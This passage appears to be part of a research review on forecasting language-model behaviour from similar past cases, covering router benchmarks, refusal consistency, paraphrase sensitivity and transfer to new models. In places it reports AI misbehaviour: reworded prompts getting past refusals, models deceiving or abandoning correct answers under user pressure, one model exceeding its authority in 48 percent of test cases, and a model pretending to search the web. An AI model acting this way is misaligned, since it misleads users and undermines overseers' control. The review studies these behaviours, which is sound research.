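| Collection | kNN's accuracy | Best router's accuracy | Oracle's lead over the best router (points) | kNN's concordance | Other routers' concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39 | 80.39 | 11.3 | 0.768 | 0.762–0.772 |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.36 | 68.38 | 14.3 | 0.665 | 0.637–0.667 |
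| EmbedLLM | 67.16 | 67.51 | 30.5 | 0.680 | 0.676–0.686 |
| R2-Bench | 82.08 | 82.12 | 12.7 | 0.887 | 0.874–0.887 |
| SPROUT | 86.78 | 86.85 | 11.1 | 0.805 | 0.794–0.804 |

Concordance measures how well a router ranks the models on each question. When one model in a pair was right and the other wrong, the router should have given the higher forecast to the one that was right. Concordance is the share of such pairs in which it did, with ties counting half. If a router gives models A, B and C chances of being right of 80, 60 and 50 percent and only B is right, it has ranked B correctly against C but not against A, so it scores 0.5 on that question.

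We can't tell how much of kNN's 0.887 concordance on R2-Bench depends on the question. Random guessing would score 0.5, but a forecaster who ignored the question and ranked the models by overall strength could score far above that if some models are much stronger than others. Lu and colleagues don't report that forecaster's concordance. Training adds very little to kNN, since no other router beat it by more than 0.006.

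### Questions that few models get right

Lu and colleagues think the routers perform at the same level because they mostly learn which models are strong overall. Their main evidence comes from hard questions, which only a few models answer correctly (for example, one to three out of nine). These questions made up 9 to 43 percent of each collection but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the oracle's lead. Routers chose models in nearly the same proportions on hard questions as on all questions. They kept picking the strongest model, even though the correct answers came from a wider range of models.

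Hard questions dominate the gap partly by definition. If two of nine models are right, a random choice misses 78 percent of the time, while the oracle never misses. Comparing the routers with chance is more informative. With the nine models in Nine-by-30k, random choice would succeed on between 11 and 33 percent of the hard questions, and kNN succeeded on 34 percent. *LLMRouterBench* reports a similar result for 20 small models. On questions that at most three of them got right, the best router found a correct model 24.6 percent of the time, compared with at most 15 percent for chance. Always choosing one strong model might also beat chance, so even this small advantage may not come from the routers' use of the question.

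Even when a router keeps picking the strongest model, similar cases may still improve its forecasts. Suppose they correctly lower the strongest model's forecast chance of success on a question from 80 to 60 percent, and the second strongest model's from 70 to 55. Both forecasts have improved, but the router still picks the strongest model. kNN can therefore be good at predicting whether a particular model will succeed and still route no better than always picking the strongest model.

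Some pairs of routers made different choices on as many as 70 percent of the questions. Yet accuracy within a pair typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because each router's choice did better than the other's on about the same number of disputed questions. We would expect this if most of their disagreements were noise.

### A larger archive

The archives may have been too small, so Lu and colleagues expanded the training set for Nine-by-30k from 23,027 to 302,371 questions, used a larger embedding model, and fine-tuned it together with each of eight routers. Average accuracy rose by 1.24 points, to 69.38 percent. kNN matched that average using the larger archive and embedding model without fine-tuning. The oracle was still 13.27 points ahead.

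The distance to the k-th neighbor scales as (k/L)^(1/d), where L is the archive size and d is the number of dimensions, so an archive 13 times larger would bring the neighbors only about 23 percent closer in ten dimensions. kNN also averaged 750 neighbors in this test, so its forecasts were not very local. The result shows that collecting more questions improves a router slowly, but it doesn't rule out a signal that appears only in much closer neighbors.

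### The oracle benefits from luck

No forecaster could match this oracle, because it picks a model after the outcomes are known. Suppose two models each have an independent 50 percent chance of getting any question right. At least one will be right 75 percent of the time, so the oracle scores 75 percent, but no router can do better than 50. Adding more such models raises the oracle's score further.

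Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, define a fairer ceiling. Let yₘ be 1 if model m answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let z be everything the router knows before it chooses. Then

oracle = average over questions of the largest yₘ

fair ceiling = average over questions of the largest P(yₘ = 1 | z)

In the example these are 75 and 50 percent. Shihab and colleagues prove that the fair ceiling always lies between the accuracy of the best single model and that of the oracle. Its exact value is hard to find, because a poor router may fail to improve on the best model even when the ceiling is higher.

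Repeated runs can remove some of the luck. Lu and colleagues collected ten replies to each Nine-by-30k test question from each model and counted a model as right if most of its replies were. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, so it kept about 93 percent of its lead over the best router. However, they measured both leads against the router's original accuracy of 68.4 percent. Majority voting might well raise the router's score, since a model that is right eight times in ten would get full credit, and the lead would then shrink further.

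Other estimates of the noise are higher. *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (Chen, 2026) attributes 12 to 36 percent of the gap to single-run noise in several groups of open models. Noise matters most when the models are nearly identical. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) studied five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random training seed. In one comparison, redistributing the responses among the versions reproduced 85 percent of the oracle's lead. For models that really differ, most of the gap seems to be repeatable, but a router can use a repeatable difference only if it can predict that difference from the question.

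### Skill over the best single model

A fairer test is whether a router beats the policy of always using the best single model. The gain fits on the usual skill scale if we treat the oracle as perfect:

skill = (router's accuracy − baseline's accuracy) / (oracle's accuracy − baseline's accuracy)

The oracle's score includes lucky successes that no router could predict, so a router can't reach a skill of 1. A router with a skill of 0.2 may therefore have achieved much more than a fifth of the achievable improvement.

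*LLMRouterBench* gives the accuracies needed for 20 small models on 15 tests and for 13 flagship models of late 2025, such as GPT-5, on ten tests. The "topic's best model" is the model that did best on the test the question came from.

| | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Topic's best model | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
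| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |
| Router's skill over random choice | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Router's skill over the best single model | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Router's skill over the topic's best model | −0.06 | −0.04 |

With random choice as the baseline, the best router closes about half the gap, as Li's kNN router did on text. But in both columns, 83 percent of that improvement comes from using the model that is best overall. The rest also comes from averages, because the router sorts past questions into 64 clusters by their embeddings and uses the model with the best average record in the new question's cluster.

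Routers may learn something within a topic despite the negative values in the last row, because the topic baseline had two unfair advantages. It knew which test each question came from, and it used the test results to pick the model. The best router still beat it by about 3 points on KORBench, a set of reasoning puzzles, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On those two tests, the embeddings must have carried some useful information beyond the name of the test.

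A few other routers beat the topic's best model by much more on ArenaHard, a test of following instructions, but those figures look unreliable. One of them, the cheapest version of GraphRouter, had almost exactly the same costs as the model Qwen3-235B and nearly the same accuracy on the other tests. It was evidently choosing that model almost every time, yet it scored 11 points higher on ArenaHard than the model alone.

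A better measure of similarity also helped. The best router for small models beat the best single model by 2.4 points with the weakest of three embeddings and by 3.9 points with the strongest. *LLMRouterBench* treats the difference between the router's scores, which ranged from 70.4 to 71.9 percent, as negligible, but it is large compared with the router's gain over the best single model.

*The Routing Plateau* reports in its appendix that the oracle leads the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, but it doesn't list the lead for every collection. The lower figure fits RouterBench, where the best router trails the oracle by 11.3 points and so has a skill of about 0.01. The upper figure fits EmbedLLM, where the skill is about 0.18. On Nine-by-30k, several routers with different embeddings scored exactly 67.34 percent, as they would if they always chose the same model. If that model is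 the best single one, kNN has a skill of 0.07, and the 1.24 points from more data and fine-tuning look more substantial, because they raised the eight routers' average gain over that model from 0.8 points to 2.0.

Shihab and colleagues used eight small models on four tests and measured skill separately on each test, so the best single model was also the best for that test's topic. The best router's skill was 0.14 on science questions and between 0.07 and 0.10 on the other tests. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, and the confidence intervals for the three routers they examined most strictly all included zero.

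Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, twice on 294 questions. The grade changed between runs in 5.37 percent of cases, so Lee counted a model as right only if it was right both times. The best model answered 245 questions correctly, and at least one model answered 274 correctly. A simple table assigning one model to each of seven types of task closed 21 questions of that 29-question gap, a skill of 0.72. Choosing by language as well recovered two more.

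That figure is probably too high, because Lee chose and scored the models on the same questions. In *LLMRouterBench*, choosing each topic's best model in hindsight closes only 22 percent of the gap for small models and 16 percent for flagship models. Lee's stricter rule doesn't explain much of the difference, since the share is still 61 percent when Lee grades a single run. The small number of questions and the choice of models and tasks may each explain some of it.

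Averages can still be worth using. Lee's final table, which also took cost into account and needed no similarity search, answered 262 questions for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69.

### Is this compatible with strong locality?

Li and Lu et al. agree that kNN does about as well as more elaborate routers. Li thinks this is because similar questions suit the same models, while Lu et al. think kNN is good enough because all the routers learn little more than coarse averages.

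Both can be partly right. Li found less agreement at greater distances among question pairs from the same test, so differences between tests can't explain the trend. Nor can overall model strength, which should raise agreement at every distance. This is evidence of a local signal, but Li's correlations don't measure its size, only how closely the grouped points follow a line, however shallow. If agreement fell only from 0.52 for the closest pairs to 0.50 for the most distant, the correlation could still be −0.9, and a router would gain almost nothing. Routers gain little over the best single model, so "strong" locality seems overstated, at least for differences between models.

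A test in *LLM Router* (2026) also suggests that kNN depends mostly on averages. When the archive held only science and technology questions, a kNN router chose a correct model for 85.4 percent of humanities and social science questions. It did so for 85.8 percent when the archive covered all the subjects. Removing whole subjects lowered the result by only 0.4 percentage points, so close neighbors can't have mattered much.

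But a graph network in the same test reached 91.3 percent with the full archive and only 85.6 percent with the restricted one. So the full archive contained useful information about the humanities questions, and kNN failed to use it. This kNN router let each neighbor vote for a model, a method that also did badly in Li's tests. The result also doesn't fit the idea of a common plateau, although one test on one group of models can't refute it.

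### How to separate local signal from averages

An experiment could settle the matter by subtracting the averages first. Write a model's success rate on a question as

success rate = overall average + model's strength + question's easiness + model's advantage on the topic + remainder

The first four terms are averages of one kind or another. Only the remainder can show that a model does unexpectedly well or badly on this particular question. The experiment would go as follows:

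1. Run every model several times on every question, and set half of the runs aside for scoring.
2. Estimate the averages from the archive and subtract them, which leaves a remainder for each model on each question.
3. Predict the remainders for new questions from those of their nearest neighbors, and check the predictions against the runs set aside.
4. Shuffle the remainders among archived questions on the same topic, and repeat the third step.

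Shuffling the outcomes of past cases within each topic keeps the topic averages but separates each case from its own outcome. If predictions from the real archive are no better than those from the shuffled one, the similar cases added nothing beyond the averages. Shuffling across topics would also destroy the topic averages, so the real archive could predict better even if the similar cases didn't help.

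*VidRouteBench* (2026) comes close to this design, though for programs that generate video. Its researchers picked the best option for each prompt using one random seed and scored it on another, which preserved 47 percent of the apparent gap. They then predicted what was left after subtracting the averages for each option and prompt. The prompts' embeddings explained about 21 percent of the variation on new prompts. A router gained 0.188, compared with 0.010 with shuffled labels and 0.642 for the oracle. The router's skill was therefore 0.29, although some of it may come from topics.

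They found almost no predictable specialization when they applied the same procedure to twelve closed language models. They suggest that the video result depends on having a choice between cheap and expensive settings, since a cheap setting is clearly good enough for some prompts. Cakiroglu and colleagues also showed that a router can find specialization when it exists. In a control where specialization was predictable, their router recovered about half of the oracle's lead.

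For forecasts about a single model, the experiment should subtract only that model's average on the topic, then test whether neighbors predict how its results differ from that average. Neighbors may indicate how hard a question is for all models, which doesn't help a router choose between them but helps predict whether a particular model will fail. The same test would work for refusals, which none of these routing studies covers.

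## Does behavior change smoothly from one input to the next?

Similar past questions may help routers so little because a model can behave quite differently on two inputs that look alike. Analog forecasting assumes that this is rare. Write p(x) for the probability that a model shows some behavior, such as refusing, on input x. The assumption, a version of Li's locality premise, is that for any two inputs

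|p(x₁) − p(x₂)| ≤ S × distance(x₁, x₂)

where S is a fixed number that limits how steeply the probability can change. If S is 2 and all the neighbors lie within 0.05 of a new prompt, their average chance of refusal is within 10 percentage points of the new prompt's.

This smoothness condition applies to probabilities, not individual replies. A model that randomly refuses each prompt with probability 1/2 meets it with S = 0, even though its replies to neighboring prompts often differ.

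If the condition holds, the expected squared error of an equally weighted kNN forecast of one new reply is at most

p(1 − p) + 1/(4k) + (S × r)²

where r is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbors. The three terms come from the randomness of the new reply, luck in the neighbors' recorded replies, and real differences between the neighbors and the new prompt. Where the probability jumps, no value of S is large enough, and the formula guarantees nothing.

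### A boundary on a line

Suppose that prompts lie on a line from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and that a model answers everything below 0.5 and refuses everything above it. The archive holds 100 evenly spaced prompts. A new prompt is at 0.49, so the model will answer it. Six of its ten nearest neighbors lie below the boundary and four above, so the analog forecast is a 40 percent chance of refusal.

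With 1,000 archived prompts, the ten nearest all lie between 0.485 and 0.495. The model answered all of them, so the forecast is correctly zero. Averaging blurs the forecast only within about 0.005 of the boundary, compared with 0.05 before.

Suppose a second model refuses at random half the time between 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.49, the best possible forecast is a 50 percent chance of refusal, which has an expected squared error of 0.25, and even a million archived prompts would not lower that error.

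With the smaller archive, the two models look much alike to a forecaster who averages ten neighbors. Using only the nearest neighbor would correct the forecast for the first model, but it is the worst choice for the second, because it replaces a correct forecast of 50 percent with either 0 or 100 percent at random.

More data can locate a sharp boundary, but the number of prompts needed grows with dimension as steeply as the number of past weather records needed to find a good analog.

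### Separating the two causes

A forecaster can tell a boundary from randomness by running prompts more than once. If a model refuses one wording with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, single replies to the two wordings disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two replies to the same wording disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the average of these two from the first leaves exactly

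(p₁ − p₂)²

For example, if the model refuses one wording 20 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, replies to different wordings disagree 56 percent of the time, and replies to the same wording disagree 40 percent of the time on average. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the 0.4 gap between the two refusal rates. Without the reruns, someone might attribute all 56 percent to the change in wording.

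Researchers who test AI agents have begun to measure consistency over repeated runs separately from robustness to reworded instructions, as in *ReliabilityBench* (2026). Many other tests run each wording only once, so their results don't separate the effect of rewording from variation between runs.

### How random refusals are

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each piece of text. At zero it always takes the most probable piece.) Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label.

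That overstates the randomness a forecaster faces, because a request counts as changing if even one of its 20 replies gets a different label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.5 percent of cases. Counting partial help as refusal cuts the average share of requests with changing labels from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. The grader also adds some noise. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5's labels changed on 81 requests, and for at least 9 of these its replies were identical.

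Labels still changed on 5 to 12 percent of requests at temperature zero, where the replies should in theory always be the same. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two possible next words are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then differs too. In that study's own tests, refusal verdicts changed between such runs in 1.0 to 4.3 percent of cases.

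The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. By this measure, 89 percent of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A forecaster can therefore use similar past requests to predict which new ones will be unstable, even though nobody can predict the replies themselves.

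The best evidence for larger models comes from *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026). Kanke asked four models to deflect a claim with a dishonest debating trick, such as attacking the speaker or changing the subject. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompt templates to make 1,200 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

| Model | Never refused | Sometimes refused | Refused every time |
|---|---|---|---|
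| GPT-5.5 | 44.1% | 7.5% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | at most 50.8% | at least 9.6% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

The limits for Claude follow from its overall refusal rate of 47.3 percent. Prompts it always refused account for 39.6 points of this, and the other 7.7 must come from prompts it refused at most four times in five.

GPT-5.5's results also give an estimate of the noise ceiling, the highest skill a forecaster could reach given the randomness between runs. Based on how often pairs of runs disagreed, a perfect forecaster would have a Brier score of about 0.017, while always forecasting GPT-5.5's overall rate of 52.8 percent would score 0.249. The ceiling is therefore about 0.93, so randomness would barely limit a forecaster on these prompts.

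Models respond less consistently to prompts near the line between what they answer and what they refuse. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless prompts that six models had refused once and sent each prompt four more times. Between 2 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the prompts received both refusals and answers. These shares are rough, because a looser rule for replies on which the two graders disagreed raised the range to 22 to 35 percent.

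### Small changes that reverse a refusal

If randomness explains so little, most of the differences between prompts must come from the prompts themselves. Kanke's templates show how abrupt these differences can be. GPT-5.5 refused 5.5 percent of plain requests to deflect a claim by changing the subject, but it refused every time when the same request began with "I'm running a political campaign". The choice of claim mattered much less, with refusal rates for the 80 claims ranging only from 19 to 30 percent when averaged over models and templates.

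A forecaster who knew only which template a prompt used would have scored about 0.020 on GPT-5.5, a skill of 0.92 out of a possible 0.93. The same method gives a skill of 0.69 for Claude. But a forecaster whose embedding matched prompts by claim, grouping all the prompts about the Berlin Wall together, for example, would have averaged over all the templates and done no better than the base rate. The boundary here is sharp but easy to locate with a similarity measure that reflects the framing, although real users' prompts are not limited to 15 templates.

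What a user asks for can matter as much as how they frame it. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send. Each was rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests in all four tries, where about 29 would be expected by chance. An embedding that mostly reflects topic would place each request next to its rewritten version.

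Some refusals survive small changes to the question. Jordan also had a model write questions that Claude Opus 5 might decline, all asking for a negative opinion about a real institution. When the writing model changed one aspect of a question that Opus had declined, Opus declined the new version at least once in four tries in 28 of 40 cases. The writing model did equally well when it had to work out the difference between lists of declined and answered questions. But when it had to cover a wide range of subjects and accusations, only 41 of 180 questions succeeded. So the examples were a much better guide to similar questions than to more distant ones.

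Results are similar for adversarial rewording. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, wrote 25 variants of each of about 65 prompts that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had refused. The models refused about 95 percent of the variants, but 28 and 32 percent of the original prompts had at least one variant that the model did not refuse. If these failures had been spread randomly across the variants, about 70 percent of the prompts would have had one, so the failures were concentrated in fewer prompts. The kind of content requested predicted them better than the style of rewording did. A model that fails to refuse one variant of a prompt is therefore more likely to fail on the others.

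### Models predicting their own refusals

If a model could report where it switches from answering to refusing, a forecaster would need fewer past cases. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested this on 300 requests about sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Four models first predicted whether they would refuse each one, then received the request in a fresh conversation.

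Gondil measures how well predictions separate refusals from answers with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A hit rate of 60 percent with a false alarm rate of 40 percent gives a d′ of 0.5, and rates of 95 and 5 percent give 3.3.

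Overall, the four models had d′ scores between 2.4 and 3.5. Near the boundary, where a model refused some wordings of a request and answered others, d′ was 40 to 75 percent lower. GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on requests it usually answered.

The first of those two figures is unreliable because models refuse hardly any of the requests in the group they consistently answer. Accuracy shows the drop more reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted its own behavior on 98.8 percent of the requests it consistently answered and 77.8 percent of those it usually answered. When a model splits two to one on the three wordings of a request, predicting the more common response for all three is right 67 percent of the time. Near the boundary between answering and refusing, Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better than that, GPT-5.2 did about the same, and Llama 3.1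 405B did mostly worse.

Gondil ran each wording only once, so nobody can tell how much of the variation near the boundary came from wording rather than chance. Three replies can only give a refusal rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so finding almost no requests between 40 and 60 percent doesn't support Gondil's conclusion that true ambiguity is rare.

The overall scores are also high largely because many cases were easy to predict. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3 percent of requests at the middle level and 57 percent at the next level up. If they answered everything at the two safest levels and refused everything at the most harmful one, a forecaster who knew only the level would have been right about 93 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted its own behavior correctly 93.0 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 did so 95.7 percent of the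 time.

Jordan's results suggest that models are worse at coming up with such requests than at recognizing them. When Opus 5 relied on introspection to write questions that it would decline, it succeeded with only 9 of 40. The writer that saw examples of Opus's past behavior succeeded with 28 of 40.

### Wording and right answers

Small changes can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. According to Heverin's review, Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changes in spacing and separators alone could greatly change accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos in 100 school mathematics problems lowered the score of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 90 to 70 percent, even though it reasoned step by step.

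Careful paraphrases change a model's behavior less. *SecJev* (2026) tested four sizes of a model built for computer security decisions on 1,400 questions and a paraphrase of each. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point at every size. The model gave the same answer to both versions of a question 95 to 98 percent of the time.

Although the average was stable, between 15 and 38 right answers became wrong, and others went from wrong to right. On one task, the 9-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 95 to 89 percent, while on another it rose from 88 to 95. A forecast of the overall rate would have stayed more accurate after the paraphrasing than forecasts for individual questions or tasks.

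*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found no reliable shift after paraphrasing 262 dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living subject or an object. This result too is about rates, so individual choices may still have changed in both directions.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score a recorded series of actions against a written instruction. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrasing. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1 steadier but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

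Changing an input's meaning usually affects a model's behavior more than changing its wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often five models gave up a correct answer under five kinds of pressure from a user. The rates ranged from 28 to 60 percent. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind. A forecaster should therefore look first for past inputs with the same kind of pressure, though differences in wording will still cause errors.

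Some behaviors are also less stable than others. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that honest choices mostly stayed honest when the prompt was paraphrased or rerun, while deceptive ones often became honest. Some of this asymmetry would arise by chance alone. If a model deceived 20 percent of the time on every prompt, a rerun would reverse 80 percent of its deceptive replies but only 20 percent of its honest ones. Whatever the cause, a single deceptive reply is weaker evidence about the next reply than a single honest one.

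### How people generalize

People also make analog forecasts when they try a model on a few questions and decide what else to trust it with. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of such forecasts. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing whether it had answered another question correctly.

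For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's predictions about the other. When it did, the similarity between the questions sometimes misled them. In one pair, both questions described soccer players who swap positions and asked where one of them ends up. People who saw a right answer to the first became more confident that the second would be answered correctly, but Llama-2-70B got the first right and the second wrong. In another pair, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong.

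A more capable model can perform worse in use if people misjudge where it will succeed. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may trust the first model only with arithmetic but the second with all mathematics. The second model will then make more mistakes on the questions it receives.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect by training a small language model, BERT, to predict people's beliefs and comparing those predictions with the answers of eight models, all now long out of date. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right. It came last for users who required 99 percent, but its score was 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best was only 0.392. Because the scores were so close and the beliefs were BERT's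 estimates, this is weak evidence that people trust stronger models too much.

### Embeddings tuned to behavior

If an embedding based on meaning groups prompts that a model treats differently, a forecaster could train one on behavior instead. Training would adjust the embedding so that archived prompts with similar refusal rates end up close together and those with different rates end up far apart. The questions about one's own garage and a neighbor's would then move apart. Refusal rates would change gradually between them, and averaging the rates of nearby prompts could work again.

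Vafa and colleagues made a related comparison between predictors of whether people would change their beliefs. A predictor built on fixed embeddings had an area under the ROC curve of 0.68, no better than one that used only whether the two questions came from the same task and whether the first answer was right (0.69). BERT, trained on the text of the question pairs, reached 0.81. The two text predictors differed in more than their embeddings, and they predicted people's beliefs rather than a model's behavior. But Torti and colleagues improved routing by changing only the embedding, so changing the embedding is promising.

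If the archive holds one reply per prompt, two prompts with the same refusal rate will often have different recorded outcomes, and such training would wrongly push their embeddings apart. Repeated runs reduce this problem. The archive also needs pairs of prompts on opposite sides of a boundary, which may be rare in ordinary use. A forecaster can create them by changing one feature of a prompt at a time, as Jordan did. But tuning cannot prepare an embedding for a feature that no archived prompt contains, such as the prefix in Ho's experiment.

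Tuning, taken to its limit, would make the distance between two prompts equal to the difference between their refusal probabilities. The smoothness condition would then always hold, with S = 1, but the forecaster would have to know a new prompt's refusal probability in order to place it, and that probability is the forecast. The embedding would then be an assessor, and looking up neighbors would only use past results to correct its errors, as Hamill and Whitaker did with rain forecasts.

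## Do past cases still apply to new models, new uses and rare failures?

Even with a perfect measure of similarity, a forecaster can only use the cases in the archive. The archive won't include the behavior of a model released last week, or tasks people have only just begun giving to models. It may also have no example of a failure that happens once in a million replies.

### From under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months

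ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of colored squares and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, and is not the share of games solved, so a model that takes many unnecessary actions to find a solution gets little credit.

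At first the old results were a good guide. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model 62.7 percent in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent in November, according to an ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Someone who expected each OpenAI model to match the one before it would have made these forecasts for the standard setup:

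| Model | Persistence forecast | Actual score | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 0.43% | 7.8% | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 62.7% | 70.3% | 1.1 |

Looking up the most similar games would not have helped in the spring, because nearly every outcome in the archive was a failure, so similar and dissimilar games led to the same forecast. Other models' results were a poor guide too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 percent in October and its larger relative Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent in November.

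The setup can matter as much as the model. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official software and got 13.3 percent. The score rose to 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that summarized a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. With these settings, Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize saw a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. Because the same model can perform so differently under different setups, an archive of past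 cases has to record the setup along with the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually hard case for expecting past results to persist, since its makers designed it around things that models could not yet do. Rates of misbehavior in ordinary chat were much steadier, and GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as a full replay did. But behavior can also change abruptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authority to complete a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI wrote this test with a real incident in mind. Developers probably work hardest on the failures they already know about, so past results for those failures may go out of date fastest.

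### What can carry over to the next version

A new model can be much better than the old one and still find the same questions hardest. Suppose that an upgrade adds the same amount, Δ, to the log-odds of success on every question:

log-odds for the new model = log-odds for the old model + Δ

If Δ is 2, questions that the old model got right 5, 50 and 90 percent of the time will have success rates of 28, 88 and 98.5 percent. The old rates are too low but still rank the questions correctly, and the forecaster can correct them by estimating only Δ from a few dozen reruns. Pacchiardi and colleagues' shared assessor, which needed only 100 answers from each new model, somewhat supports this idea, but only for familiar kinds of questions.

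The correction breaks down where the old model failed every recorded attempt. Success rates of one in a thousand and one in a million both look like zero in an archive of ordinary size, but a Δ of 7 raises the first to 52 percent and the second to only 0.1 percent. The old model's probabilities would have distinguished the two cases, but nobody had measured them precisely enough.

Rerunning a small sample of tasks can show that a model's success rate has changed. Suppose the old rate was 1 percent and the new model solves five of ten randomly chosen tasks. If the rate were still 1 percent, the chance of solving at least five would be about 1 in 40 million. Ten tasks are too few to measure the new rate well, but they are enough to show that the old one no longer applies. A small sample can also save considerable money, since the standard test of GPT-6 Astra cost ARC Prize $26,000.

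### Recent models on conversations from 2023

Uses change more gradually than models do. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026), Sheahan and Carroll tested how much this matters by replaying old public conversations on recent models. They took the conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had agreed to release their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

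The OpenAI researchers picked about 100,000 of these conversations at random and had five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each. They graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure and compared these forecast failure rates with the rates in real ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The errors were 1.86 times as large as when the researchers replayed a model's own conversations.

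That is respectable for data two or three years old, but the failure rates range over four orders of magnitude, so a forecaster could look good just by knowing which failures are common. Comparing models within each failure category removes this advantage. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often each failure occurred in the replays and by how often it occurred in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. With five models, swapping the first and third in an otherwise correct ranking would give 0.6. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to get a fair idea of which model is worst for a given failure, with some mistakes.

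This method reuses only the old prompts. The replies in WildChat come from models that few people still use, so an analog forecast from them would mostly describe GPT-3.5. The prompts still brought out calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model pretended to search the web. GPT-5.1 did this at a similar rate on WildChat prompts and in real use.

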